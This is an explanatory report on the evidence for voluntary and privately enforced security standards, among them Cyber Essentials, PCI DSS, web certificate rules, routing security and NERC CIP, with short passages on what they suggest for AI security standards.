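The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014. It is much narrower than NIST's framework and covers only five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, user accounts, protection against malware, and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation fills in a questionnaire, its board signs off the answers and an assessor reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of its systems. Both certificates last a year.

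Monthly certifications rose from 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024, according to Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). By then 31,294 organisations held a certificate, which is under 1% of those eligible, according to the news site The Record. That low share partly reflects the size of British businesses, about 95% of which have fewer than ten staff. Among private businesses with 250 or more staff, 30.8% were certified.

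Some users had little choice about getting the certificate, because the government requires it for certain contracts. 35% of users gave this as their main reason for first getting one, the most common answer.

The five Cyber Essentials controls seem sound. Pye Tait Consulting cite a study by Such and colleagues, who checked 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one of 20 small and medium-sized companies. The controls would have dealt fully with 69% of them and partly with another 29%. But the certificate adds protection only if organisations wouldn't have installed the controls otherwise. Users rated how fully they would have installed them without the scheme, and gave average scores of 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. They may have overestimated. One large business said it had found 500 to 600 computers near the end of their supported life only because of Cyber Essentials.

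### What the insurance figures can show

The most quoted evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance. In 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. A later figure was 92%. In the UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister said "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits.

The comparison proves less than that. In the invented example below, the certificate has no effect. Careful organisations make a claim once every hundred years on average and careless ones once every ten, and most of the certified organisations are careful.

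| | Careful organisations | Careless organisations | Total claims in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with a certificate | 9,500, making 95 claims | 500, making 50 claims | 145 |
| 10,000 without one | 3,000, making 30 claims | 7,000, making 700 claims | 730 |

The certified group makes 80% fewer claims purely because of who is in it. The example assumes that careless organisations make ten times as many claims as careful ones, and that careful ones are much more common in the certified group. Even if every certified organisation were careful and every other one careless, the gap would be 90%, so self-selection alone could produce the real gap of 92% only if the difference were more than tenfold. Some of the real gap is therefore probably due to the controls. The published percentages don't show how much, and they come without the number of claims behind them.

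The impact evaluation's design couldn't separate the two explanations. Pye Tait Consulting considered questioning organisations before and after certification, which would have taken at least a year. Instead, it surveyed 606 current and former users once, alongside 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It couldn't match the two groups in detail. It also decided against measuring successful attacks, because attacks may be rare and victims may not admit to them.

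The results are therefore mostly opinions. 82% of users were confident that the controls protect them against common threats, but organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security. Pye Tait Consulting put this down to overconfidence among the uncertified. That may be right, but the answers would also fit a scheme that made little difference. Only 8% of users had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, and 57% said it was too hard to judge.

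Better evidence may come from organisations that impose the scheme on others. The *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, from IASME, the company that runs the scheme, quotes the wealth manager St James's Place. St James's Place requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms and reports about 80% fewer incidents. Self-selection matters less because the partners didn't choose to be certified. But the figure is self-reported, has no comparison group, and is evidence for a requirement rather than for a voluntary standard.

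IASME also describe a programme that paid for 311 small and vulnerable organisations to reach Cyber Essentials Plus. A future programme of this kind could choose among applicants by lottery. Comparing a few years of incident reports from applicants who were and weren't chosen would then give better evidence of the programme's effect on security than all the surveys so far.

### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001, the security counterpart of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to assess its security risks, choose controls for them, and keep reviewing both. Outside auditors issue the certificate. The organisation decides which parts of itself to include, so a certificate may cover one data centre and leave out the head office.

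Tens of thousands of organisations hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but peer-reviewed research on the standard has mostly examined its financial effects. One study of 111 public announcements of certification, for example, found that share prices rose more than wider market movements could explain. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) uses the same approach for ISO/IEC 27001 and Cyber Essentials. Investors may well be right to welcome a certificate, but it can raise profits by winning customers even if it stops no attacks.

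Mirtsch et al. (2021) asked 125 certified companies in Germany why they sought certification, what effects they had noticed and what obstacles they had met. The survey included no uncertified companies, so it can't show how similar companies fared without a certificate. Studies comparing break-ins at certified and uncertified companies are much harder to find.

In the Cyber Essentials evaluation, 42% of the 53 organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. With so few organisations, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 55%. These organisations may still have complied with ISO/IEC 27001, which lets them leave out a control if they can justify it. But a customer who assumed that a certified organisation had all five controls in place would often have been wrong.

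### Common Criteria

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard dating from the 1990s, certifies products such as operating systems and the chips in identity cards, whereas Cyber Essentials and ISO/IEC 27001 certify organisations. Many vendors seek Common Criteria certification because government buyers ask for it.

1. The vendor writes a document called a security target. It identifies the exact version and settings of the product, the threats it should resist and the functions that resist them.
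2. The vendor chooses a licensed laboratory and pays it.
3. The laboratory examines the design and tests the product. There are seven assurance levels, and higher ones demand more thorough work.
4. A government body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

A Common Criteria assurance level describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined a product, and the examination covers only the threats listed in the product's security target. Windows 2000 got a level 4 certificate in 2002, but its requirements assumed non-hostile users and casual or accidental attacks. The certificate was therefore consistent with the serious security holes that Microsoft kept fixing for years afterward.

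Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, was a prominent critic of the payment arrangement. Vendors can choose their laboratory, so one that fails too many products may lose business to a more lenient one. In 2008 Anderson, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch showed that they could cheaply tap card details and PINs from two approved models of payment terminal. They blamed both the terminals' design and the incentives in the evaluation process.

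Defenders of the system reply that the government body licenses the laboratories, reviews their reports and can withdraw the licence of one that is too lenient. If buyers had to pay for testing instead, many would be paying for the same test, and most couldn't afford it. Governments have also written standard lists of requirements for common types of product, which makes it harder for a vendor to choose easy threats to be tested against.

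This is a fair reply to the charge that laboratories can pass whatever they like, but the reviewers mostly depend on the laboratory's own account of its testing. Honest evaluators also miss flaws. In 2017 researchers found that chips from Infineon, some certified at level 5, had been generating weak encryption keys for years. Estonia therefore had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

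It is still unclear whether certified products are safer on average. Auditors told the US Congress in 2006 that the American scheme's effectiveness was difficult to measure. More recently, Adam Janovsky and colleagues matched certificates with public vulnerability records and found that products evaluated against certain requirements had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. But vendors that accept demanding requirements may already build better products, which could also explain the result.

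### How King and Lenox studied Responsible Care

The most rigorous evidence on voluntary standards comes from the chemical industry. US law requires many factories to report their toxic emissions, and the government publishes the figures, so researchers can compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with companies that didn't.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) traces the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme to a series of accidents in the 1980s that ruined the industry's reputation, above all the gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The main US trade association launched the programme in 1989 and required members to follow its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices, as a condition of membership. The codes told companies to keep reducing pollution but didn't say by how much. Each company assessed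 its own progress. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They couldn't simply compare total emissions, because large plants emit more and some products are dirtier to make than others.

1. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how toxic it is and added up each plant's emissions.
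2. For each branch of the industry in each year, they calculated the emissions to expect from a plant with a given number of employees.
3. They subtracted the expected figure from the actual one. A plant with a positive result was dirtier than its peers.
4. They averaged the results for each company's plants and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme in 1990. After that, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter model that tracked changes within each company, but that model depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it hadn't helped.

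The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the same years, so anyone who looked only at the total could have credited Responsible Care with the drop.

### Later studies of Responsible Care

Dirty companies may have joined because they found it hard to cut pollution and wanted advice. If so, their slow progress would be weak evidence of the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this source of error with an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome.

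Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain the idea in an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, with the example of Dow Chemical. If local regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes part of the programme, although nobody in Louisiana has put pressure on that plant. Researchers can estimate the effect of membership itself by looking at many plants like the one in Louisiana. The method fails if companies carry cleaner technology from one plant to another.

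The published version, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found no significant average effect in most of its calculations and increases of 7% to 9% in a few. The exact figure evidently depends on the data and method, but neither version found the average reduction in pollution that the programme was meant to achieve.

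*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), however, used a similar method and found that members' plants had fewer accidents. One plausible reason is that a company is more likely to take good advice when it would suffer from ignoring it. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

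The association later added outside checks, which became mandatory from 2005, according to *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019). The checks seem to have done little to reduce accidents. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) compares members and non-members across 1,136 facilities before and after the change and reports no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, however, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

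Members did gain from the programme in other ways. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up the programme. Li and Khanna (2018) found in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* that members had fewer planned government inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. Inspectors may have taken membership as a sign of good conduct, though there was little support for this in the pollution figures.

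### How far the chemical evidence applies to security

AI developers, unlike chemical plants, face intelligent opponents who study their defences. A filter that removes 90% of a pollutant this year will probably do so next year, but a jailbreak filter may fail as soon as someone finds a way around it. So an AI security standard could do less good than Responsible Care even if companies followed it perfectly.

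The incentives in AI are closer to those in the chemical industry, because AI developers also share a reputation and outsiders can't easily see how carefully each one works. If anything, weak AI developers could hide behind a voluntary standard more easily than dirty chemical companies could, because no law makes them publish the plant-by-plant figures that chemical companies must. King and Lenox doubted that anyone could repeat their work in many other industries.

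The contrast between accidents and pollution may also apply to AI security. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses something valuable, so it has its own reason to follow a standard for protecting them. If a user jailbreaks its chatbot and harms a stranger, the stranger bears much of the harm. By this reasoning, voluntary standards should improve weight security more than jailbreak resistance. This is a guess based on one industry, but researchers could test it.

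### When nobody enforces the standard

None of these cases provides strong evidence that a security standard reduced incidents when organisations were free to ignore it, mostly because nobody collected the data that could have shown it. Cyber Essentials has the most promising figures, but it is also the standard that large buyers have required. The unenforced programme in the only case with good data probably reduced accidents but not pollution.

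Outside checks alone may not be enough. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with American nuclear operators' own programme, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful. That programme could report lax operators to a government regulator that could shut plants down. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists clear, impartial evaluation among the features effective programmes share, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

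AI companies could avoid the same gap in the data if they started counting incidents before a standard took effect and if companies that declined to adopt it also reported theirs. Researchers could then compare changes among adopters and non-adopters within a few years. The proposed incident exchange, SAFE, would collect reports in a common form, but only from its own members.

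## How have security standards been enforced without a law?

American nuclear operators took their own safety programme seriously partly because a government regulator could shut a plant down. A private body can have similar power if it controls something companies need. It can require companies to meet a security standard to get access, then fine or exclude those that break it.

Card companies enforce a security standard by threatening to cut off shops that don't meet it, and shops lose customers if they can't take cards. Browser makers do the same with the companies that vouch for websites. The networks that make up the internet have also agreed on a security standard, but nobody can cut off a network that ignores it.

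### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data. Card companies published the first version in 2004 to replace their separate rules. In 2006, Visa, Mastercard and three others founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which has maintained the standard since. Its requirements fall into 12 groups and include encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and testing security regularly.

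The council can't fine a shop. Enforcement works through contracts:

1. A card company requires the banks that handle shops' card payments to make those shops follow the standard.
2. Each bank puts the same duty into its contracts with shops.
3. Every year, large shops generally hire an assessor approved by the council, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire.
4. If a shop breaks the rules or loses card data, the card company can fine the bank, which usually passes the bill on to the shop.

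After thieves stole data on about 130 million cards from the payment processor Heartland, the company agreed in 2010 to pay up to $60 million to settle claims from banks that had issued Visa cards.

Even so, many companies let their controls lapse between annual assessments. Verizon, which sells PCI DSS assessments, also checks companies some months before their annual assessment. The figures below are from its *2024 Payment Security Report* and cover organisations that had nearly all passed an earlier assessment.

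| Year | Organisations with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In 2023 only one organisation in seven complied fully, but the average organisation had more than 95% of its controls in place. Full compliance is a harsh measure because a single lapse is enough to fail. The samples also seem small, as the published percentages are consistent with 63 organisations in 2023 and 34 in 2022. Verizon attributes the 2023 drop partly to the work of preparing for a new version of the standard.

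The weakest area in 2023 was regular security testing, where fewer than half of the organisations had everything in place. That is worrying because companies find their other lapses through testing. Security Magazine (2015) reported that most companies tended to upgrade their security only when an annual check was approaching.

### Breaches at certified companies

Heartland had passed its PCI DSS assessment before the theft. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the breach and put it back within weeks, once it had passed a new assessment. The retailer Target had also passed a PCI DSS assessment about two months before thieves began taking data on 40 million cards in November 2013.

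According to Information Security Buzz, Verizon reported in 2017 that none of the breached organisations it had investigated was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This is some evidence that the controls work. If compliance made no difference and 45% of organisations were non-compliant at any given moment, the chance that ten breached organisations would all be non-compliant would be about 3 in 10,000.

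But investigators who arrive after a theft know where to look, and with so many requirements they can nearly always find one that the company had missed. And if a company can pass its assessment but be non-compliant at the time of a theft, its certificate is a poor guide to whether customers' card data is safe.

### How browsers enforce rules on certificates

When someone visits a hospital's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, which is a signed statement from a company called a certificate authority that a particular encryption key belongs to that web address. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities. Any authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any address, so one careless authority puts every website at risk. A criminal who got a false certificate for the hospital's address and could redirect its traffic could impersonate the site.

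Certificate authorities and browser makers write the rules together in the CA/Browser Forum, founded in 2005. Its Baseline Requirements took effect in July 2012. They require an authority to:

- check that an applicant controls the web address, for example by asking for a random code to appear on the site
- revoke a certificate within 24 hours if someone has stolen its key, and within five days for many other faults
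- pass a regular outside audit
- limit how long certificates last, which since March 2026 has meant at most 200 days.

The forum has no power to punish anyone, but a browser maker can remove a certificate authority from its list of trusted authorities. The browser then shows a full-page warning to anyone who visits a site using that authority's certificates, so no website owner will buy from that authority.

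Outsiders can find many violations because certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs. In 2015, Google used these logs to discover that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a test certificate for google.com without permission. Since 2018, Chrome has required authorities to log all new certificates.

### Symantec and Entrust

In March 2017, after an outside researcher found more faulty certificates from Symantec, Google's engineers said that Symantec had failed to ensure proper checks on at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number at 127.

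Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in early 2015, so an immediate ban would have broken much of the web. Chrome instead stopped accepting the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, postponed its own final step because more than 1% of the top million websites still hadn't replaced their Symantec certificates. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in the company.

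Entrust lost Google's trust more gradually. In March 2024 it disclosed that it had issued about 26,000 certificates without a link that the rules required, and it failed to revoke them in time. Ristić (2024) explains in *Entrust in Trouble* that technical faults matter little if they happen once or twice and the authority handles them well. But Entrust's problems went back to 2020. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, published on 27 June 2024, cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve.

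Chrome rejects Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024 but accepts older ones until they expire. Apple and Mozilla set cut-off dates later that month, according to DigiCert. In January 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another certificate authority.

In both cases, Google acted because it no longer trusted the authority to follow the rules, which is better than waiting until criminals have used a false certificate. The removals show that browser makers enforce the standard, but there is no good estimate of how many attacks this has prevented.

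### Why securing internet routes mainly helps others

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. Each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the system they use doesn't check whether the announcement is true. A network can therefore receive somebody else's traffic by announcing their addresses, whether by mistake or on purpose, which specialists call a hijack.

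The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) is a two-part defence. The holder of a block of addresses registers a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks check the announcements they receive against these records and can filter out any that are invalid.

Registration protects the holder only if other networks filter. Du, Testart and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind Your MANRS* that filtering takes time and money, while the harm from a hijack usually falls on an internet provider's customers rather than on the provider. Networks have even less incentive to block packets with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood victims with traffic. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues explain in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* that blocking outgoing forged packets protects other networks but not the network doing the blocking.

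A network that filters out false routes can still lose its own traffic to a hijacker. It may reject a false route to the hospital's addresses and send its packets along the genuine one, but if the next network on the way doesn't filter, that network may forward them to the hijacker. *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of such collateral damage.

According to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), operators tend to register first because it carries little risk, and put off filtering because they fear blocking legitimate traffic. That fear is reasonable because many invalid announcements come from mistakes in the records rather than from hijacks. Tian and colleagues traced routes to addresses with invalid announcements between April and July 2026. Traffic still headed only towards the invalid destination in about a quarter of tests where no other route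 existed, and in fewer than 10% of tests where there was an alternative.

### Do MANRS members do better?

Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a voluntary initiative, began in 2014 and had more than 1,300 participants by June 2026, according to MANRS (2026). Internet providers that join must register their addresses and stop false announcements from their customers, but blocking forged packets is only recommended. When Du and colleagues studied the initiative in 2022, it sent members private reports on their conduct but didn't rigorously enforce its rules.

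| Measure | MANRS members | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Address space with signed RPKI records, May 2022 | 58.2% | 30.2% of non-members' |
| Large networks that passed on no RPKI-invalid announcements, May 2022 | 11 of 24 (46%) | 31 of 86 non-members (36%) |
| Medium-sized networks that passed on none, May 2022 | 91.3% | 92.4% of non-members |
| Networks that let forged packets out, year to August 2019 | 25.0% | 22.0% of tested networks in general |

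The first three rows come from Du and colleagues and the last from Luckie and colleagues. Members did clearly better than non-members at registration, which carries little risk and helps them directly. They did no better at blocking forged packets, although most had publicly committed to it. Much of the lead in registration may be due to who joined. MANRS opened a programme for cloud companies in 2020, and members such as Amazon and Cloudflare then registered many addresses.

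About 95% of member internet providers met the registration rule. For the filtering rule, Du and colleagues report that over 83% of member networks complied fully, but that figure includes networks that passed on no announcements and so couldn't fail. Of the 435 that passed on customers' announcements, 301 (69%) complied fully. None of the 24 large networks complied fully, though half had a failure rate of 2.5% or less.

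Publicity seems to help. Luckie and colleagues privately told networks that they were letting forged packets out, with no visible effect. When they began publishing the networks' names on operators' mailing lists, fixes rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and most of the vulnerable networks they found stayed unfixed. MANRS now publishes scores for network operators. In its *Community Survey Results*, from early 2026, 38 respondents slightly preferred letting failing members leave, or stay listed with bad publicity.

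RPKI registration has spread far beyond MANRS. In *Routing Security Update*, Gorman (2026) puts coverage at 61.7% in April 2026 for the older and more common type of internet address. He credits training and outreach, but also service providers that require their customers to register, which makes those providers small-scale gatekeepers.

### When does private enforcement work?

A company that thinks only about money will follow a standard if

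C < p × L

where C is the yearly cost of following it, p is the yearly chance that a gatekeeper notices a violation and acts, and L is what the penalty would cost. Suppose compliance costs a certificate authority $200,000 a year and removal from browsers would cost it $10 million. With a 1% chance of removal, the expected loss is $100,000, so breaking the rules pays. With a 10% chance it is $1 million, and following them pays.

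The three cases suggest that the threat works under three conditions.

| Condition | Payment cards | Web certificates | Internet routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper gains from security | Yes, since fraud is expensive for card companies and their banks | Yes, since false certificates endanger browser users | Weakly, and no one body controls access |
| Outsiders can observe violations | Partly, through yearly checks and patterns of fraud | Largely, through public logs | Partly, by measuring from outside |
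| The penalty is credible | Fines are; exclusion is rarer | Yes, even against large authorities | Mostly just bad publicity |

A threatened penalty is more credible when imposing it would do the gatekeeper little harm. Google could remove Entrust with little harm to itself because websites could buy certificates elsewhere and had months to switch. By contrast, a network that disconnected a large neighbour might cut its own customers off from part of the internet.

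Gatekeepers also tend to enforce the rules whose violations they can see. Anyone can find a missing link in a public certificate, but the logs don't show whether an authority guards its keys properly. Browser makers have to rely on auditors to check that, much as card companies do.

### Power and paperwork

Private enforcement gives a few companies a lot of power. Chrome accounts for roughly two thirds of web browsing, so Google alone can close a certificate authority's business. Google's policy is to keep an authority only if its value to Chrome users exceeds the risk, which leaves Google wide discretion. Google also runs its own certificate authority, which competes with the ones it judges. Its decisions on Symantec and Entrust look well founded, but neither company could appeal to an independent body within the system.

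Innocent parties pay too. Thousands of website owners had to replace certificates that they had bought in good faith.

Small firms have the least say. Visa and Mastercard imposed fines over a suspected data theft at Cisero's, a family restaurant in Utah. The restaurant's bank took about $10,000 from its account and sued for more. The owners countersued, arguing that investigators had found no proof of a theft and that they had been given no fair chance to dispute the fines.

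The certificate system puts less burden on small firms than PCI DSS does, because its detailed rules apply to the certificate authorities. A small website can get a free certificate automatically in minutes. Under PCI DSS, every shop is responsible for its own compliance, although it can avoid much of the work by having a specialist handle card data.

### Who could be the gatekeeper for AI?

| Possible gatekeeper | Interest in security | What it can observe | Penalty |
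|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Mixed, because AI developers are also large customers | Account security and hardware, but usually little about the model | Cutting off computing power, which is severe but hard to believe against a major customer |
| Model repositories | Fairly strong, because malware drives users away | File formats, signatures and known malware, but not most backdoors | Removing a model, which is easy, though the publisher can go elsewhere |
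| App stores | Strong for harm to phones, weaker for other harm | The app and its permissions, but not a model on a remote server | Removal from phones, which matters less to developers that sell to businesses |
| Large buyers | Strong, because they suffer if the system fails | Whatever the contract lets them test or audit | Cancelling the contract, if another supplier is good enough |

Cloud providers have the most power over developers that rent their computers, but they don't have this power over a developer with its own data centres. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also own stakes in leading AI companies, so they would lose money by cutting those companies off.

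Model repositories are the closest match to browsers, at least for open-weight models. A site such as Hugging Face could refuse unsigned models and pickle files, and anyone could check whether it did. Outsiders can also observe jailbreaks fairly easily, because anyone with access to a chatbot can try one. But a repository couldn't enforce a ban on backdoors, because no scanner finds them reliably.

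Large buyers, such as banks and hospital groups, meet the first condition best. A single hospital has little bargaining power. If every buyer wrote its own requirements, AI suppliers would face the kind of overlapping rules that card companies imposed on shops before 2004. Buyers could instead agree on one standard and share test results, as long as enough of them would reject a supplier that failed.

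## When did voluntary security standards become law, and what changed?

Private gatekeepers can enforce a standard only if they control something that companies need. Nobody had such control over American power companies or pipelines, and the government eventually made security rules compulsory in both industries. The US Department of Defense had a large buyer's power over its contractors, but for years it relied on their own assurances that they met its standard. The British government turned part of a voluntary code for household devices into law. In all four cases, it is easier to find out how the voluntary period ended than whether the binding rules made anyone safer.

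### US electricity

American power companies set up the organisation now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) after a blackout across the north-east in 1965. NERC wrote rules for keeping the grid stable, for example by running it so that it could survive the sudden loss of a power station, but it couldn't force anyone to follow them. The companies it oversaw funded its $13 million budget through their dues. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, this made it difficult for NERC to act forcefully.

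On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and operators whose alarm software had failed didn't react in time. The blackout spread to an estimated 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. The task force's *Final Report on the Implementation of Task Force Recommendations* (2006) puts the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

The official investigation found seven violations of NERC's voluntary standards and causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts (U.S. Department of Energy, 2004). CBS News reported at the time that the Ohio company and others had largely ignored many of the rules. The task force made 46 recommendations, and the one it considered most important was that Congress make the standards mandatory. Some private enforcement already existed. Many western companies wrote the rules into their contracts for buying power,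 and a regional council in the north-east subjected violators to increasing scrutiny from their peers and the public. The task force thought both methods had helped but still wanted a law.

Congress passed the Energy Policy Act in July 2005, and President Bush signed it that August. The electricity industry still drafts the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its regional bodies then audit companies and can fine them.

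Cybersecurity became part of this system although no attacker had caused the blackout. NERC had adopted a temporary cybersecurity standard in August 2003, the month of the blackout, and given companies until January 2005 to comply fully. Outsiders can't tell how many did, because NERC shared the results only confidentially with a committee of its own board, according to the task force's *Final Report on Implementation of Recommendations*. A permanent set of standards, NERC CIP (Critical Infrastructure Protection), replaced the temporary one in 2006 and became mandatory in 2008. It now consists of 14 standards on subjects such as staff training, network boundaries and suppliers.

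Earlier evaluations credit NERC CIP with giving utilities a basic level of security and making them more aware of the risks, but some critics say it encourages companies to tick boxes. In the summary by Sahin, Sahin and colleagues in *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, these evaluations deal with procedures and preparedness rather than the number of successful attacks.

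### What practitioners say about NERC CIP

For that study, published in 2025, Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 people in the United States who work with NERC CIP. They recruited them through LinkedIn, industry mailing lists and personal contacts, and spoke to each for about an hour between May and July 2024. The interviewees averaged 15 years' experience with the standards. Nineteen had implemented the standards at a utility, 11 had helped draft them, ten had worked as consultants and eight had audited companies. Most had done more than one of these jobs.

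Two researchers independently sorted the answers into themes and then settled their differences. The table gives the number of people who raised each problem.

| Problem | Interviewees (of 22) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear duty to report attacks | 22 | A failed login might or might not count as an "attempt to compromise" |
| Gathering evidence for audits takes a great deal of time | 22 | One company spent about 2,000 hours on it |
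| Too little money or too few staff | 18 | New tools have to wait for the next budget |
| Detailed rules that don't suit every company | 18 | Staff must check every source of software patches every 35 days |
| Slow drafting | 17 | A standard may take two to four years to come into force |
| Detailed rules that go out of date | 16 | The password rule demands a mix of character types |
| Auditors who don't understand power equipment | 16 | Utilities spend audit time teaching them the basics |
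| General rules that leave companies unsure what to do | 14 | Some utilities struggle to write the required supply-chain plan |
| No allowance for small lapses | 14 | One missed patch is a violation |

Some of these complaints conflict. Detailed rules are easier to audit, and eight interviewees thought that utilities and auditors needed them to reach the same understanding. But such rules go out of date, and a patching schedule written for office computers may not suit a power station that can rarely shut down. General rules last longer, but six interviewees said that they complicate audits because a company and its auditor may reasonably interpret them differently.

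Seven interviewees said that small utilities need step-by-step instructions, while large ones can work out their own solutions. Sahin and colleagues therefore suggest that a standard should require an outcome, which auditors would judge, and include a detailed but optional way to achieve it. An AI standard could do the same for model signing, so that a small developer could copy a working procedure and a large one could use its own.

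The drafting process also has weaknesses. The drafters are volunteers with other jobs, and six interviewees doubted that utilities always send their best people. Four described conflicts of interest, such as small utilities joining a drafting team to keep themselves out of a standard's scope. When FERC ordered a standard on monitoring internal networks, the drafters finished in about a year, though one interviewee thought they hadn't understood how hard the standard would be to follow. Companies then need time to comply. FERC approved a new version of the physical security standard in September 2026, and Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* gives the compliance deadline as October 2028.

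### Compliance against security

Everyone Sahin and colleagues interviewed valued the standards as a baseline, but many described ways in which complying with them can make a utility less secure. Sixteen said some utilities take staff away from operations and maintenance to prepare for an audit, and ten thought the preparation took more effort than its security benefit justified. Nine described mock audits, in which staff rehearse their answers.

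An outdated rule can also prevent a company from adopting a better practice. Security specialists now often prefer a long passphrase to a short, complicated password, but one former auditor pointed out that the rule on character types gets in the way of passphrases.

Penalties may also discourage honesty. A utility sees hundreds or thousands of minor attacks a day, and one interviewee said of the reporting rule, "We could report a bunch of noises or we report nothing." Eight said utilities hesitate to report incidents because they don't trust the authorities or know what will happen next. Another warned that auditors who punish small faults make people want to hide what they are doing. Yet 17 of the 22 considered fines essential, and 12 thought the current ones don't deter enough.

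These interviews are better evidence of how the rules cause trouble than of how often they do. Nineteen of the interviewees had done compliance work themselves, and the study didn't measure security, so it can't show whether the 2,000 hours would otherwise have gone into better defences. Sahin and colleagues recommend software that collects evidence automatically, and give NP-View as an example. One of them works for Dragos, which owns the product.

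Other industries make similar complaints. *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024), from the White House's cybersecurity office (ONCD), covers 86 responses, many from trade associations. A financial industry group wrote that many security chiefs spend between 30% and more than 50% of their time on compliance. The respondents had an obvious interest in lighter regulation. The office had also asked them about overlapping rules, a problem that a single good standard might reduce.

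### US pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for the security of American pipelines. Congress had given it the power to regulate them by 2007, but TSA instead issued voluntary guidelines in 2011, and the industry maintained that it didn't need regulation. TSA revised the guidelines in March 2018 to include most of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

That December, GAO, the congressional auditor, criticised the programme in a report. The guidelines concentrated on "critical facilities" but didn't define them clearly, and the operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had decided they had no such facilities. TSA's pipeline security branch had shrunk from 14 full-time staff in 2013 to one in 2014. Its method for choosing which pipelines to inspect still used 2010 figures for how much each one carried. For five years, TSA had also not tracked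 whether operators acted on its recommendations, so it couldn't tell whether the voluntary approach was working.

TSA corrected some of these faults over the next two years. But in a May 2021 workforce review, it found that it still lacked qualified cybersecurity staff and needed 41% more people for its pipeline work.

That same month, criminals broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US east coast. They used a password for an old remote-access account that had no second login check. Colonial shut the pipeline for several days, drivers queued for petrol, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. TSA had asked Colonial to take part in a voluntary cybersecurity review before the attack, but the company had put it off.

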